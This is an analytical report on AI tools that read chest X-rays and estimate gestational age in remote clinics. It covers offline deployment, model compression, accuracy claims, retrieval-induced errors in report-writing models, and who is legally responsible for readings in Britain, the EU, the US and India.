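Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these numbers, because the reports don't include how many patients the devices were used on. The reports also rarely establish what caused the harm. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes injuries reported after operations that used an AI navigation system. The system's owner replied that the reports show only that the system was in use at the time.

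Missed disease is especially unlikely to appear in such a database. Even software that works as intended misses some ill patients, so a missed case may not look like a malfunction. Someone also has to discover the mistake, and a patient who gets worse may go to a different hospital or die at home undiagnosed. Even where staff are present to notice, health systems record only about half of harmful events, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

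In August 2026, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI's engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report and follow up with whoever sent it, according to HIT Consultant. They can also issue warnings about faults that affect other hospitals. This should make it easier to find out what went wrong, but someone still has to notice the error and report it.

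Researchers can find more errors by reviewing an AI's advice than by waiting for someone to report an injury. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of an AI language model that gave advice in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged that the model had made a harmful recommendation in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%). In 67 of the 115, clinicians had let the recommendation into the patient's final record. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the AI. The model did not read X-rays, but a similar review of imaging software would show how many of its errors clinicians catch.

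## X-ray machines and laptops that run the software on the spot

In edge deployment, AI software runs on the X-ray machine or a local computer instead of a distant server, so staff can get a result without an internet connection. This suits remote regions, but if the results never leave the clinic, they are harder to review, and the people who would notice and correct the software's mistakes may not see them.

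### BPL Cortex

BPL Medical Technologies, an Indian manufacturer, sells a mobile X-ray machine with built-in software called BPL Cortex. The software comes from 5C Network, a Bengaluru company that also runs a teleradiology service for about 2,000 clinics. According to The South First's *X-ray machines that think* (2026), the software needs only an ordinary processor and 16 GB of memory, about what a basic laptop has, and takes 15 to 20 seconds per image. It first classifies a chest X-ray as normal or abnormal, then lists any abnormal findings, such as a pneumothorax or an enlarged heart.

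The newspaper describes patients learning in less than a minute whether they can go home, but the companies are more careful. BPL Medical Technologies' *BPL Cortex RADS AI* leaves the final reading to a radiologist and warns against using the software as the sole basis for a diagnosis. In 5C Network's *The X-ray that reads itself*, a clinician signs the final report. A clinic that sent patients home on the software's "normal" result alone would be ignoring these conditions.

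5C Network also sets up its software on the assumption that a radiologist will look at the image. The software flags a possible nodule even when the probability is low, and the company's founder, Kalyan Sivasailam, told The South First that the radiologist can then decide. In the newspaper's example, 24 out of 100 flags turn out to be wrong. A radiologist might dismiss many of the 24 at a glance, but a nurse would probably have to refer all 100 patients.

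### Making a model small enough

Large neural networks usually run on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once but are expensive and use a lot of power. To run a network on an ordinary processor, engineers have to reduce the memory and arithmetic it needs. A network with *N* weights, each stored in *b* bits, takes up *N* × *b* / 8 bytes, so one billion weights need 4 GB at 32 bits and 1 GB at 8 bits.

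Engineers call this saving quantisation. It replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a fixed step *s*:

*w*′ = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

Eight bits allow 256 different values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighboring values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004. Many of these small errors cancel out when the network computes its weighted sums. But the final score can still shift slightly, and an X-ray with a score close to the threshold can change from abnormal to normal.

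Engineers can also delete weights that are close to zero, train a small network to reproduce a large one's scores, or shrink the image. According to *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues, 2025), 5C Network's full system reads each X-ray at three sizes (224, 320 and 512 pixels across) and averages the results. The largest size accounts for 63% of the pixels, so dropping it would avoid much of the computation. However, the detector on BPL's machine is 358 mm wide, so a 5 mm nodule is about seven pixels across at the largest size and only three at the smallest.

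Neither 5C Network's product page nor The South First names the methods behind Cortex or compares its accuracy before and after compression. Comparing overall accuracy would not be enough. If one X-ray in 100 shows a pneumothorax, a compressed model could miss half the pneumothoraces that the full model finds, and its overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

Researchers in Nepal have tested a model that runs offline on standard laptops. *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Offline CNN Framework Utilizing Multi-View Chest X-Rays* (2025) compares its results with radiologists' consensus for 522 adults. Across 14 findings, its sensitivity was 68% and its specificity 99%, so it raised few false alarms but missed about a third of the findings. Small pneumothoraces on images from portable machines were among its most common misses. The misses may have more to do with a shortage of training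 examples than with the model's size, but the researchers did not test a larger version.

### Testing the claim of 99.8%

5C Network says its software is right 99.8% of the time when it calls a chest X-ray normal. The company's own study, by Subramanian and colleagues, including Sivasailam, reports similar figures. It covers 157,369 X-rays from everyday use in the company's teleradiology service, as well as a larger trial.

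In the teleradiology service, radiologists saw the software's findings first and accepted or rejected them. Automation bias could have led them to accept some wrong results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from radiologists who read the X-rays independently. Some of the published numbers also can't be right. The software reportedly found 100.35% of tuberculosis cases, and the breakdown by age adds up to about a million more X-rays than the stated total. The results for each age group give different values for "recall" and "sensitivity", which are two names for the same quantity.

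The claim also depends on how many of the X-rays are abnormal. For patients aged 18 to 40, Subramanian and colleagues give a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 98.5%. The South First says that 40% to 60% of chest X-rays are normal. If half are normal and those accuracy figures apply to the choice between normal and abnormal, then out of 1,000 X-rays the software would miss 10 abnormal ones and correctly clear about 492 normal ones. About one "normal" result in 50 would be wrong, compared with the one in 500 that the claim implies. For 99.8% of "normal" results to be right at that accuracy, only about 9% of the X-rays could be abnormal.

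A better test would use the compressed version that BPL ships, on images from BPL's machines. Radiologists would read the images without seeing the software's results, and the full version would be run on the same images to show how much accuracy is lost to compression. If the radiologists checked 1,500 "normal" results and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 0.2%, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 1,500 results. 5C Network handles more than 15,000 scans a day, so enough images should be easy to find.

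In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026), the Thai company Perceptra tested its software on 19,871 X-rays from the Bangkok hospital that supplied the training data, then on 5,992 from 13 hospitals across Thailand. Radiologists checked the answers used to judge the software on both sets. The chance that the software scored an X-ray without a given condition higher than one with it rose from 0.6% at the Bangkok hospital to 3.0% elsewhere. Both figures are low, but the fivefold increase shows why testing at one hospital is not enough. The training data excluded blurred images and images from portable machines, both of which remote clinics are likely to produce.

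India's medical device regulator, CDSCO, already asks for some of this evidence. In its *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), it tells manufacturers to describe any differences between the version they tested and the version in the finished device, and to assess how these could affect safety. Compression is one such difference.

### What a clinic loses without a connection

5C Network uses radiologists' corrections from its teleradiology service to improve its software. A team of 100 people processes the corrections, and the company updates each model every three months. A clinic that stays offline sends no corrections back, so the company won't learn about errors specific to that clinic's patients. The clinic also keeps using the old version until somebody installs the new one. If the software suddenly starts calling too many X-rays normal, nobody elsewhere will see the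 change.

Software on an offline machine is also harder to recall. CDSCO says recalling software can mean uninstalling it from devices, and it expects manufacturers to be able to trace which version each user has. A company may be able to switch off a connected machine remotely, but for an offline one it has to phone the clinic or send someone. Over three months, a clinic that takes 30 X-rays a day would read about 2,700 images with a faulty version.

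A clinic working offline also can't ask a distant radiologist about a doubtful image, but it could still connect for part of the day. An uncompressed image from BPL's detector takes up about 16 MB (2,560 × 3,072 pixels at two bytes each). Sending one takes about two minutes at one megabit per second, a slow connection, so a clinic could send a day's 30 X-rays in about an hour. Scores and version numbers are small enough to send by text message. Cortex already lets radiologists review images remotely when there is a connection. Even an hour online each night could therefore allow monitoring, updates and a radiologist's second reading the next day, while patients still got an immediate result from the software.

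Some clinics may still prefer to keep their images on site to protect patients' privacy. They could send only the scores, but then a radiologist could not check the images.

### Electricity and image quality

BPL's machine works without internet but needs a mains supply of 230 volts, give or take 10%, according to 5C Network. A clinic where the voltage often falls below 207 would need a stabiliser or another source of power. Smaller battery-powered X-ray units avoid this problem, but India's medical research council (ICMR, 2025) validates handheld systems only as specific pairs of X-ray source and detector. A clinic that replaced a broken detector with a different model would be using an untested combination, and the software's scores might shift, as they did between machines in Lesotho and South Africa.

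5C Network included poor images in its training data because patients in Indian clinics are often badly positioned and the quality of the equipment varies. Its full system also checks that an image is a chest X-ray and straightens it if it is tilted, but no software can recover part of a lung that lies outside the picture. The radiographer has to notice that and decide whether a second exposure is worthwhile.

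### Photographs of film

Many clinics still use X-ray film, which most tuberculosis software can't read. Genki, one of the products WHO has approved, accepts photographs of film as well as digital files. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the analog divide*, compared the two formats using X-rays of 1,466 adults from mobile screening in Ho Chi Minh City, 58 of whom had tuberculosis. They printed the digital images on film, put each film on a light box in a dark room and photographed it with a mid-range Samsung phone on a tripod. Ten doctors who treat tuberculosis also read the digital images.

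| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 1,408 people without TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 79.0% | 84.8% | 214 |
| Genki, digital files | 79.3% | 95.2% | 68 |
| Genki, photographs | 79.3% | 92.1% | 111 |
| Genki, digital files, lower threshold | 91.4% | 89.3% | 151 |
| Genki, photographs, lower threshold | 91.4% | 81.1% | 266 |

At the lower thresholds, photographs produced 76% more false alarms while finding the same number of cases. That may be acceptable where sputum tests are plentiful, since the software did better than the doctors even with photographs. But photographs raised the scores of healthy people, so a clinic would need a separate threshold for photographs. The threshold for reaching a sensitivity of 91.4% was 0.20 for digital files and 0.23 for photographs.

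Results in a rural clinic would probably be worse. The study used fresh prints of good digital images, whereas film in a clinic may have faded or spent too long in the developer, and a nurse photographing it against a window with a phone will get glare, shadows and a tilted picture. The sensitivity figures may also be too high for both formats, because nobody tested the sputum of people whom both a radiologist and another program had cleared. DeepTek, which makes Genki, ran the software itself and sent the scores to the researchers.

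### Software that writes reports

A score doesn't tell a nurse what is wrong, so some developers have turned to models that write a report. Such a model produces text one word (or part of a word) at a time. It uses the image and the words so far to estimate the probability of each possible next word:

*P*(report | image) = *P*(*w*₁ | image) × *P*(*w*₂ | image, *w*₁) × *P*(*w*₃ | image, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

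The software chooses each word of a report based partly on the words before it, so it can write a common phrase even when the image gives little support for it. The resulting sentence may be as fluent as a correct one, and a clinic can't adjust a threshold for it as it can for a score.

Janus-Pro-CXR is a small model of this kind, with one billion weights. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*. They built it from a free model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and trained it further on 384,208 images from two public collections and 11,156 from 27 Chinese hospitals. It produces a result in one or two seconds on a laptop but, unlike Cortex, needs a graphics card.

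The researchers then tested the model on 296 patients at three hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported separately on each patient, one starting from the model's draft and the other from scratch. A senior radiologist corrected and approved the reports before anyone used them.

When junior radiologists worked from the model's draft, the average quality score rose from 4.12 to 4.36 and the average time per report fell from 148 seconds to 121. But when experts compared the model's unedited reports with those the junior radiologists wrote without help, at least three of the experts preferred the model's version in only 30.4% of cases. The model was also weak on fractures and other subtle findings. The study is good evidence that a small model can help a junior radiologist when a senior one checks the result, but it offers little support for giving the unedited report to a nurse.

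### How old reports lead to new errors

A clinic that can't afford to train its own model might try retrieval instead. The software searches an archive for X-rays that resemble the new one and gives their reports to the model as examples. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 X-ray studies using LLaVA-1.5, a general model with no special training in radiology. For each study, the software retrieved three reports from an archive of 400.

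| | Image only | With similar reports | With deliberately mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies with any unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Studies with an unsupported finding that also appeared in the old reports | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Overall agreement with the correct findings (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |

The old reports doubled the model's agreement with the correct findings, so a developer who looked only at that measure would think retrieval had worked. To check how often unsupported findings might match the old reports by chance, the researchers compared the image-only reports with old reports the model had not seen. They found such a match in 18% of studies, far below 76%.

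In 95% of the model's reports, at least eight consecutive words were copied from an old report and did not appear in the correct one. The copied text included "right breast is absent", a detail of another patient's medical history.

The errors began with the search, which matched X-rays mostly by the patient's anatomy and the way the image was taken, not by disease. For 24 of the 28 studies with no abnormality, it retrieved at least one abnormal report. It retrieved three normal reports for the other four (14%), which is poor but better than the roughly 2% (0.28³) expected if the search had ignored disease entirely and 28% of the archive had been normal.

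A small local archive makes a good match less likely. If one X-ray in 100 shows a particular disease, an archive of 400,000 has about 4,000 examples, while an archive of 400 has about four, perhaps none from a patient of similar build in a similar position. A hospital archive may also contain few normal X-rays, because the patients are ill, in which case a healthy patient's X-ray will usually be matched to one that shows disease. Idoko and colleagues warn that the resulting false findings would lead to unnecessary referrals where specialists are scarce. They did not vary the size of the archive, so this part of their argument is plausible but untested.

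The sample was also narrow, since the 100 studies came from only 27 patients. LLaVA-1.5 missed most of the real findings under all three conditions, and a model trained in radiology might copy less from the example reports. Discarding the less similar reports would not have helped much, because the similarity score did not predict which ones would cause errors. Keeping only reports that shared findings with the new X-ray removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the examples without losing useful ones. But the researchers used the correct answers to choose those reports. A clinic would not have those answers, so it would need another reliable program to choose the reports.

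### General-purpose models

A clinic could also show an X-ray to a general-purpose chatbot. Bai and colleagues compared Janus-Pro-CXR with ChatGPT 4o on 300 X-rays from the Chinese hospitals. Experts gave ChatGPT's reports an average quality score of 1.70 and Janus-Pro-CXR's 3.22. Janus-Pro-CXR had an advantage because it had trained on other X-rays and reports from the same hospitals. ChatGPT 4o is also much less capable than the general-purpose models of late 2026, so its score doesn't show how well they read X-rays.

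The leading commercial models run on their companies' servers, so a clinic needs an internet connection to use them. Bai and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT 4o has 200 billion weights. Even at 8 bits each, these would take up 200 GB, more than 12 times the memory that Cortex uses. A general-purpose model could still be useful to a clinic that is online for part of the day, but someone would first have to test that version on X-rays like the clinic's own. If the company later replaced the model, the clinic would need a new test.

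### Ultrasound by novices

Ultrasound software can guide an untrained person in taking the image and then read it. Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, tested a battery-powered handheld device that estimates how far a pregnancy has advanced. They enrolled 400 pregnant women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and established the true age of each pregnancy with a specialist's early scan.

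At later visits, staff with one day of training moved the probe across the woman's abdomen in a series of ten-second sweeps. The device showed them how to move it but displayed no ultrasound image. If a sweep was too poor to use, they had to repeat it. Qualified sonographers then measured the fetus with a full-sized machine. Between 14 and 27 weeks of pregnancy, the results were almost the same:

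| | Novices with AI | Sonographers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 3.2 days | 3.0 days |
| Estimates within a week of the true age | 90.7% | 92.5% |

An ultrasound device that uses AI to estimate gestational age works without the internet, but its developers advise against using it after 37 weeks of pregnancy, according to the UNC Institute for Global Health and Infectious Diseases' *AI-enabled ultrasound revolutionizes gestational age estimation in low-resource settings* (2024). The manufacturer, Butterfly Network, supplied the devices and helped build the software into them. An earlier system, described in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, ran offline on mobile phones.

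A Google team found similar accuracy with a different system in Chicago and Nairobi. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports an average error of 4.2 days for novices with AI and 4.5 days for the standard method. The software rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago, where the novices had a handout and a short demonstration, and 1.8% in Nairobi, where they had six hours of practice. The sites differed in other ways, but a few hours of training may well prevent many poor images.

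These results are stronger than any available for Cortex, but the task is easier. The ultrasound software estimates one number, while a chest X-ray can show dozens of diseases. Repeating a sweep takes seconds and involves no radiation. Like a tuberculosis score, the device also has a blind spot. Stringer and colleagues excluded twins and known major abnormalities from their study, and a novice who sees no image is unlikely to notice either.

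The FDA approved the device in March 2026. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in routine care at six Zambian clinics, mostly by nurses, midwives and clinical officers. Staff there also learn to find the fetal heartbeat on the screen. The project supplies training, supervision, technical support and mobile data, so these clinics have far more help than they would with the device alone. The researchers are studying whether staff and patients accept the scans and whether clinics can keep providing them, but not whether mothers and babies are healthier as a result.

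## Who answers for a reading: an island X-ray service and the law

The Isles of Scilly, off Cornwall in England, offer X-rays only one day a week. Huczmann and Underwood (2026), in *A mixed-methods service evaluation of point-of-care imaging by non-radiographers*, found that patients there waited a median of six days for an X-ray, and up to 90 in extreme cases. They propose letting the islands' own doctors and nurses take the images while a radiographer supervises remotely. Although this plan relies on a remote person rather than software, it raises some of the same legal questions as AI triage about who may do each part of the job and who is liable for mistakes.

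### Six days for an X-ray

The proposed model is called PIXAR, short for "point-of-care imaging for X-ray access using remote operators". GPs, nurses and other registered professionals on the islands would X-ray limbs, chests and pelvises by following set protocols, and a radiographer would oversee them remotely.

On Scilly, the main delay comes before the X-ray. An older article in HSJ, a magazine for British health managers, describes a digital machine at the islands' hospital that could share images instantly with specialists on the mainland. Software that read the image in ten seconds would not shorten the median six-day wait for the X-ray. The weekly timetable doesn't fully explain this wait. If doctors requested X-rays evenly through the week and every patient got a place at the next session, the median would be about three and a half days. With a median of six, many patients probably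 miss the next session, perhaps because it is full or they can't get there.

These waits occurred under the existing weekly service. The case for PIXAR comes from interviews with six groups of stakeholders, who blamed the delays for unnecessary transfers off the islands and said that some people avoided care altogether. They supported letting other professionals take X-rays, given proper training and supervision. In their abstract, Huczmann and Underwood call PIXAR "clinically safe" but report no waiting times, image quality or repeat X-rays under the model, which they designed themselves. They make a good case that the islands have a problem and that people there want this solution, but a trial would have to test whether a nurse who takes a few X-rays a week can keep producing good ones.

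If PIXAR allows more X-rays to be taken on the islands, there may not be enough staff to read them. Cornwall's radiology workforce is 26% below what it needs, and Huczmann and Underwood expect the gap to reach 45% by April 2027.

NHS Orkney, in the far north of Scotland, is instead piloting a portable X-ray machine that goes to the outer islands, so patients do not have to travel to the main town for what is usually a five-minute appointment. This could keep experienced radiographers in charge of the images, but patients would still have to wait for the machine to reach their island.

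### Britain: a trained person has to evaluate the image

In England, Scotland and Wales, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, divide the work between four kinds of duty holder. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, updated in 2024, describes them:

- The referrer requests the X-ray.
- The practitioner decides whether it is justified.
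- The operator carries out a practical part of the work, such as taking the image.
- The employer writes the procedures and decides who may fill the other roles.

Referrers and practitioners must be registered health professionals. An operator can be anyone with adequate training whom the employer has authorised, so a Scilly nurse could lawfully take X-rays after the right course. One person can hold several roles. If the nurse and the supervising radiographer work for different organisations, both employers must co-operate and share information, under a duty added by *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

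The same amendments define "clinical evaluation" as interpreting the information from an exposure, "including the outcome and implications". According to the Society of Radiographers' briefing *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations*, this is an operator's task, and anyone who does it needs training. The British Institute of Radiology advises employers to reassess their skills regularly. The person reading the image does not have to be a radiologist. A procedure from University Hospitals Birmingham (2023) accepts an assessment by the emergency doctor who requested the image. For some examinations, the operator enters an automatic report in the computer system, and the referrer becomes responsible for the full evaluation.

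Software can't take this role under the current rules. The amendments treat it as equipment if it "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation", which makes it the operator's tool. The government's guidance describes such software as an optional aid that "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* also reserves responsibility for the evaluation to qualified and trained humans.

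The word "autonomously" appears in the government's guidance but not in the 2024 amendments, and the guidance is not binding. Only a court could rule on what the regulations mean. But inspectors may refer to the guidance when deciding whether to act, so a hospital that let software sign off X-rays would take a considerable legal risk.

These rules would probably prevent a British team from screening for tuberculosis as the teams in Lesotho did, with nobody routinely reading the X-rays. The WHO's recommendation doesn't override national law. The team could comply by having a trained radiographer evaluate each X-ray, but the software would then no longer replace the reader.

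British employers must also keep an inventory of this software, listing the maker, brand, version in use and years of installation. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales (2026) adds that they must set acceptable performance criteria and act when the software falls short. Recording the version is useful because an update can make an old threshold unsafe, as happened with CAD4TB. But the inventory only records the change, so somebody still has to test the updated software.

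### What the National Commission would change

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on AI. The commission's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 recommendations within weeks, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

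Members of the Commission agreed at an early meeting that uncertainty about who is liable was a significant obstacle to adopting AI, according to MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. In its final report, the Commission proposes sharing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would state which risks each has to control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after the software is installed. The health department would bring health organisations together to make sure that patients who receive substandard care can get redress.

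A contract can settle whether the manufacturer or the hospital pays. It is less help to the patient, who hasn't signed it. A small clinic may also have to accept whatever terms the vendor offers.

The Commission also wants new products to earn authorisation in stages, working first under close supervision and gaining fuller authorisation once they have performed safely in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. For systems that make decisions by themselves, the Commission suggests oversight that would "mirror" how regulators assess health professionals, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. This could give autonomous reporting a route to approval. But Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said at the launch that patients want AI that "supports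 rather than replaces clinicians", and that the recommendations deliver this. That is hard to reconcile with approving software meant to work without a human reader.

For now, the promised changes concern the software as a product. The MHRA committed to draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers may update AI devices, and it will consult in 2027 on how to classify them. It is also testing ways to monitor devices after hospitals install them. None of this amends IR(ME)R, so unless ministers changed those regulations too, a trained person would have to evaluate the image even if the software had full MHRA authorisation.

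Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the principle that clinicians should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. It was disappointed that the Commission made no specific proposals on product liability law, which lets patients claim from manufacturers. The main British product liability statute dates from 1987, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that a hospital downloads. Medical Protection has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but the gap it describes is real. A patient who can't easily claim from the manufacturer is likely to claim against the doctor or the hospital.

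### The European Union: a certificate for the product

Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, written by a consultancy soon after ChestLink got its European certificate in 2022, explains what the certificate covers. EU law puts diagnostic software in a higher risk class the more harm a wrong decision could cause:

| Worst likely effect of a wrong decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm | III |
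| Serious deterioration, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

ChestLink is in class IIb. Hardian Health guesses that ChestLink's maker argued a missed abnormality could seriously harm a patient but was unlikely to kill one. Hardian Health finds this argument reasonable for X-rays that would otherwise wait months for a report, but less clearly so for emergencies. A remote clinic has both kinds of patient, and the nearest CT scanner may be hours away, so a missed pneumothorax could do more harm there than in the hospital for which the maker made its case.

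The certificate lets a company sell the product for a stated purpose, but it doesn't make every use of the product lawful. A separate EU directive on radiation makes a "practitioner" responsible for each medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of the result, and each country writes this into its own law. Hardian Health concludes that a qualified human must hold this responsibility. That helps explain why a doctor in Leiden still approves every ChestLink result four years after certification.

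The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight. Manufacturers of high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic software, must design it so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias and override or stop it. Organisations that use the software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't plainly require someone to look at every image, so a hospital might argue that checking a sample is enough. A clinic that assigned oversight to a nurse with no training in X-rays would find it much harder to argue that it had complied. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, but EU lawmakers have moved to delay it to August 2028.

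The law on compensation will change sooner. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely.

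Proving a defect may still be hard. If a manufacturer correctly states that its software finds 90% of cases, a patient in the other 10% has been harmed by a product that worked as described. The legal test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court could decide that patients are entitled to expect no more than the stated 90%, or that they are entitled to expect a clinic not to rely on such a figure alone.

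### The United States: the FDA refuses an exemption

Most radiology software reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of such software, asked the agency to exempt four types of device from the process under certain conditions. These included software that helps radiologists find or diagnose disease and software that reorders their queue. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, manufacturers would have assessed the risks themselves and decided what monitoring their products needed after sale.

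The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, rejecting the idea that a company with one cleared product can safely skip review for the next. For one type of detection software, the agency had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or results. Many of the manufacturers already had similar products on the market.

Harrison.ai also argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA disagreed, because it may not be clear whether a patient is ill until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy. If trained radiologists can't be relied on to spot a fault as they work, a nurse in a village clinic is even less likely to.

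Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The FDA recommended another way to speed up improvements, called a predetermined change control plan. In this plan, the manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application.

In June 2026, the FDA formally placed some software with such a plan in class II, its middle risk category, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026). The decision is less relevant to autonomous reading than it may sound, because the order covers software that measures things in images and the classification had applied since February 2023. Manufacturers still have to go through 510(k), test on independent data and describe situations where the software may fail.

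American law can allow software to read medical images autonomously. In 2018, the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist interpreting them. But a manufacturer needs authorisation for that specific use, and other laws can still require a human reader. Federal mammography rules, for instance, require a qualified doctor to interpret the images.

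The main professional societies have opposed autonomous AI in radiology. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of such AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance. They argued that software often performs worse outside the hospitals where its developers trained it, and that it should build a record under supervision before it works autonomously. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' draft standards on integrating AI with reporting workflows describe software as analysing images "in addition to" formal reporting.

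The radiologists' societies have a professional interest in this outcome, but the evidence from Lesotho, South Africa and Thailand supports their point about performance in new places. Their case is weaker for clinics without a radiologist. Building up a record under supervision is a good plan for a hospital in Boston, but where nobody can supervise the software, it could mean that patients continue to get no reading at all.

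American doctors bear most of the liability for AI errors. HealthExec's *From Capitol Hill to a hospital near you* explains that they are usually expected to treat the software as a supplement and rely on their own judgement, which leaves them liable for the result. Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* that it is unclear who in the US should set the rules, validate the software and pay when something goes wrong. They describe new guidance in which the country's main hospital accreditor asks hospitals to form AI committees and test the software on their own patients. The American Medical Association wants to make developers of autonomous systems accept liability for misdiagnoses and insure themselves against them.

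### India: free screening and the right to claim

India has about a quarter of the world's tuberculosis cases, but its rules don't fully cover what a clinic may do with a software result. The national telemedicine guidelines of 2020 allow AI to help a doctor diagnose but forbid it to counsel patients or prescribe. They apply to remote care, so they don't settle whether a screening camp may send someone home because of a low score. The makers of BPL Cortex avoid the problem by leaving the final reading to a doctor.

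Indian patients can bring claims about poor medical care to consumer courts, which are meant to be quicker and cheaper than ordinary ones. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 also allows claims against the manufacturers of defective products. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that care a hospital provides free to everyone falls outside consumer law. Public tuberculosis screening is usually free, so a villager whose disease the software missed at a government camp would probably have to prove negligence in an ordinary court. Someone who paid for the same reading at a private clinic could go to a consumer court. The poorest patients, who are the most likely to depend on software readings, are therefore the least able to claim for wrong ones.

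### Ordering, interpreting, acting and paying

Debates about whether AI can "replace" a radiologist often treat responsibility as one thing. It is easier to see what the law allows by separating four duties:

| Duty | Can software hold it now? | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the X-ray | No | The clinician who requested or approved it, and the employer |
| Interpreting it | Not in Britain; elsewhere it depends on the use and on national law | The person assigned to evaluate it, the employer and, for a defect, the manufacturer |
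| Acting on the result | No, though a protocol can fix the next step | The clinician, the employer and perhaps whoever wrote the protocol |
| Answering for harm | No | A person, an employer or a manufacturer |

Mass screening complicates ordering, which otherwise looks like the simplest of the four. A doctor who requests an X-ray for a coughing patient has weighed the benefit against the radiation. At a village camp, a team may X-ray every adult, so the officials who designed the programme make the real decision. British law still requires a registered practitioner to take responsibility for justifying each exposure, so software could suggest who needs an X-ray but couldn't hold that role.

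National differences matter most for interpretation. A manufacturer may be allowed to sell software that issues reports, while the hospital that buys it is not allowed to use those reports without a human. A ministry planning to replace readers has to check the rules on both sale and use. European device approval or a WHO recommendation will not be enough if the country's own radiation law assigns the evaluation to a person.

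A fixed threshold replaces much of a clinician's judgment about how to act on a result. In Manila, for example, a score of 32 or more meant a sputum test. A nurse who follows such a rule doesn't really decide anything about the patient. The team that chose the threshold decided in advance roughly how many cases it would miss, yet a claim after a missed case is more likely to name the nurse or the clinic. If the software flags someone and nobody arranges the test, the failure is more familiar to courts, which already deal with lost results and forgotten referrals.

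A regulator can act against an employer that breaks the radiation rules, even if no patient was harmed. To get compensation, the patient usually has to bring a separate claim. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that AI has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales, so the software can't be the defendant. In practice, compensation comes from an employer, an insurer or a manufacturer. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, has published guidance on how its schemes apply when AI is involved.

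### A nurse who can't read the X-ray

Many of the people who would use the software in remote clinics can't judge an X-ray image themselves. Vendors and health services often answer worries about AI by promising that a named clinician remains responsible, but this is less reassuring when that clinician can't check the software's reading.

The software in the earlier example wrongly clears five ill people for every 1,000 patients. A nurse who uses it to see 30 patients a week will send home someone with the disease about once every seven weeks. She can't learn anything from the X-ray beyond the score, and she won't find out about the mistake unless the patient comes back. Making her responsible for the reading would not help her find the missed patients sooner.

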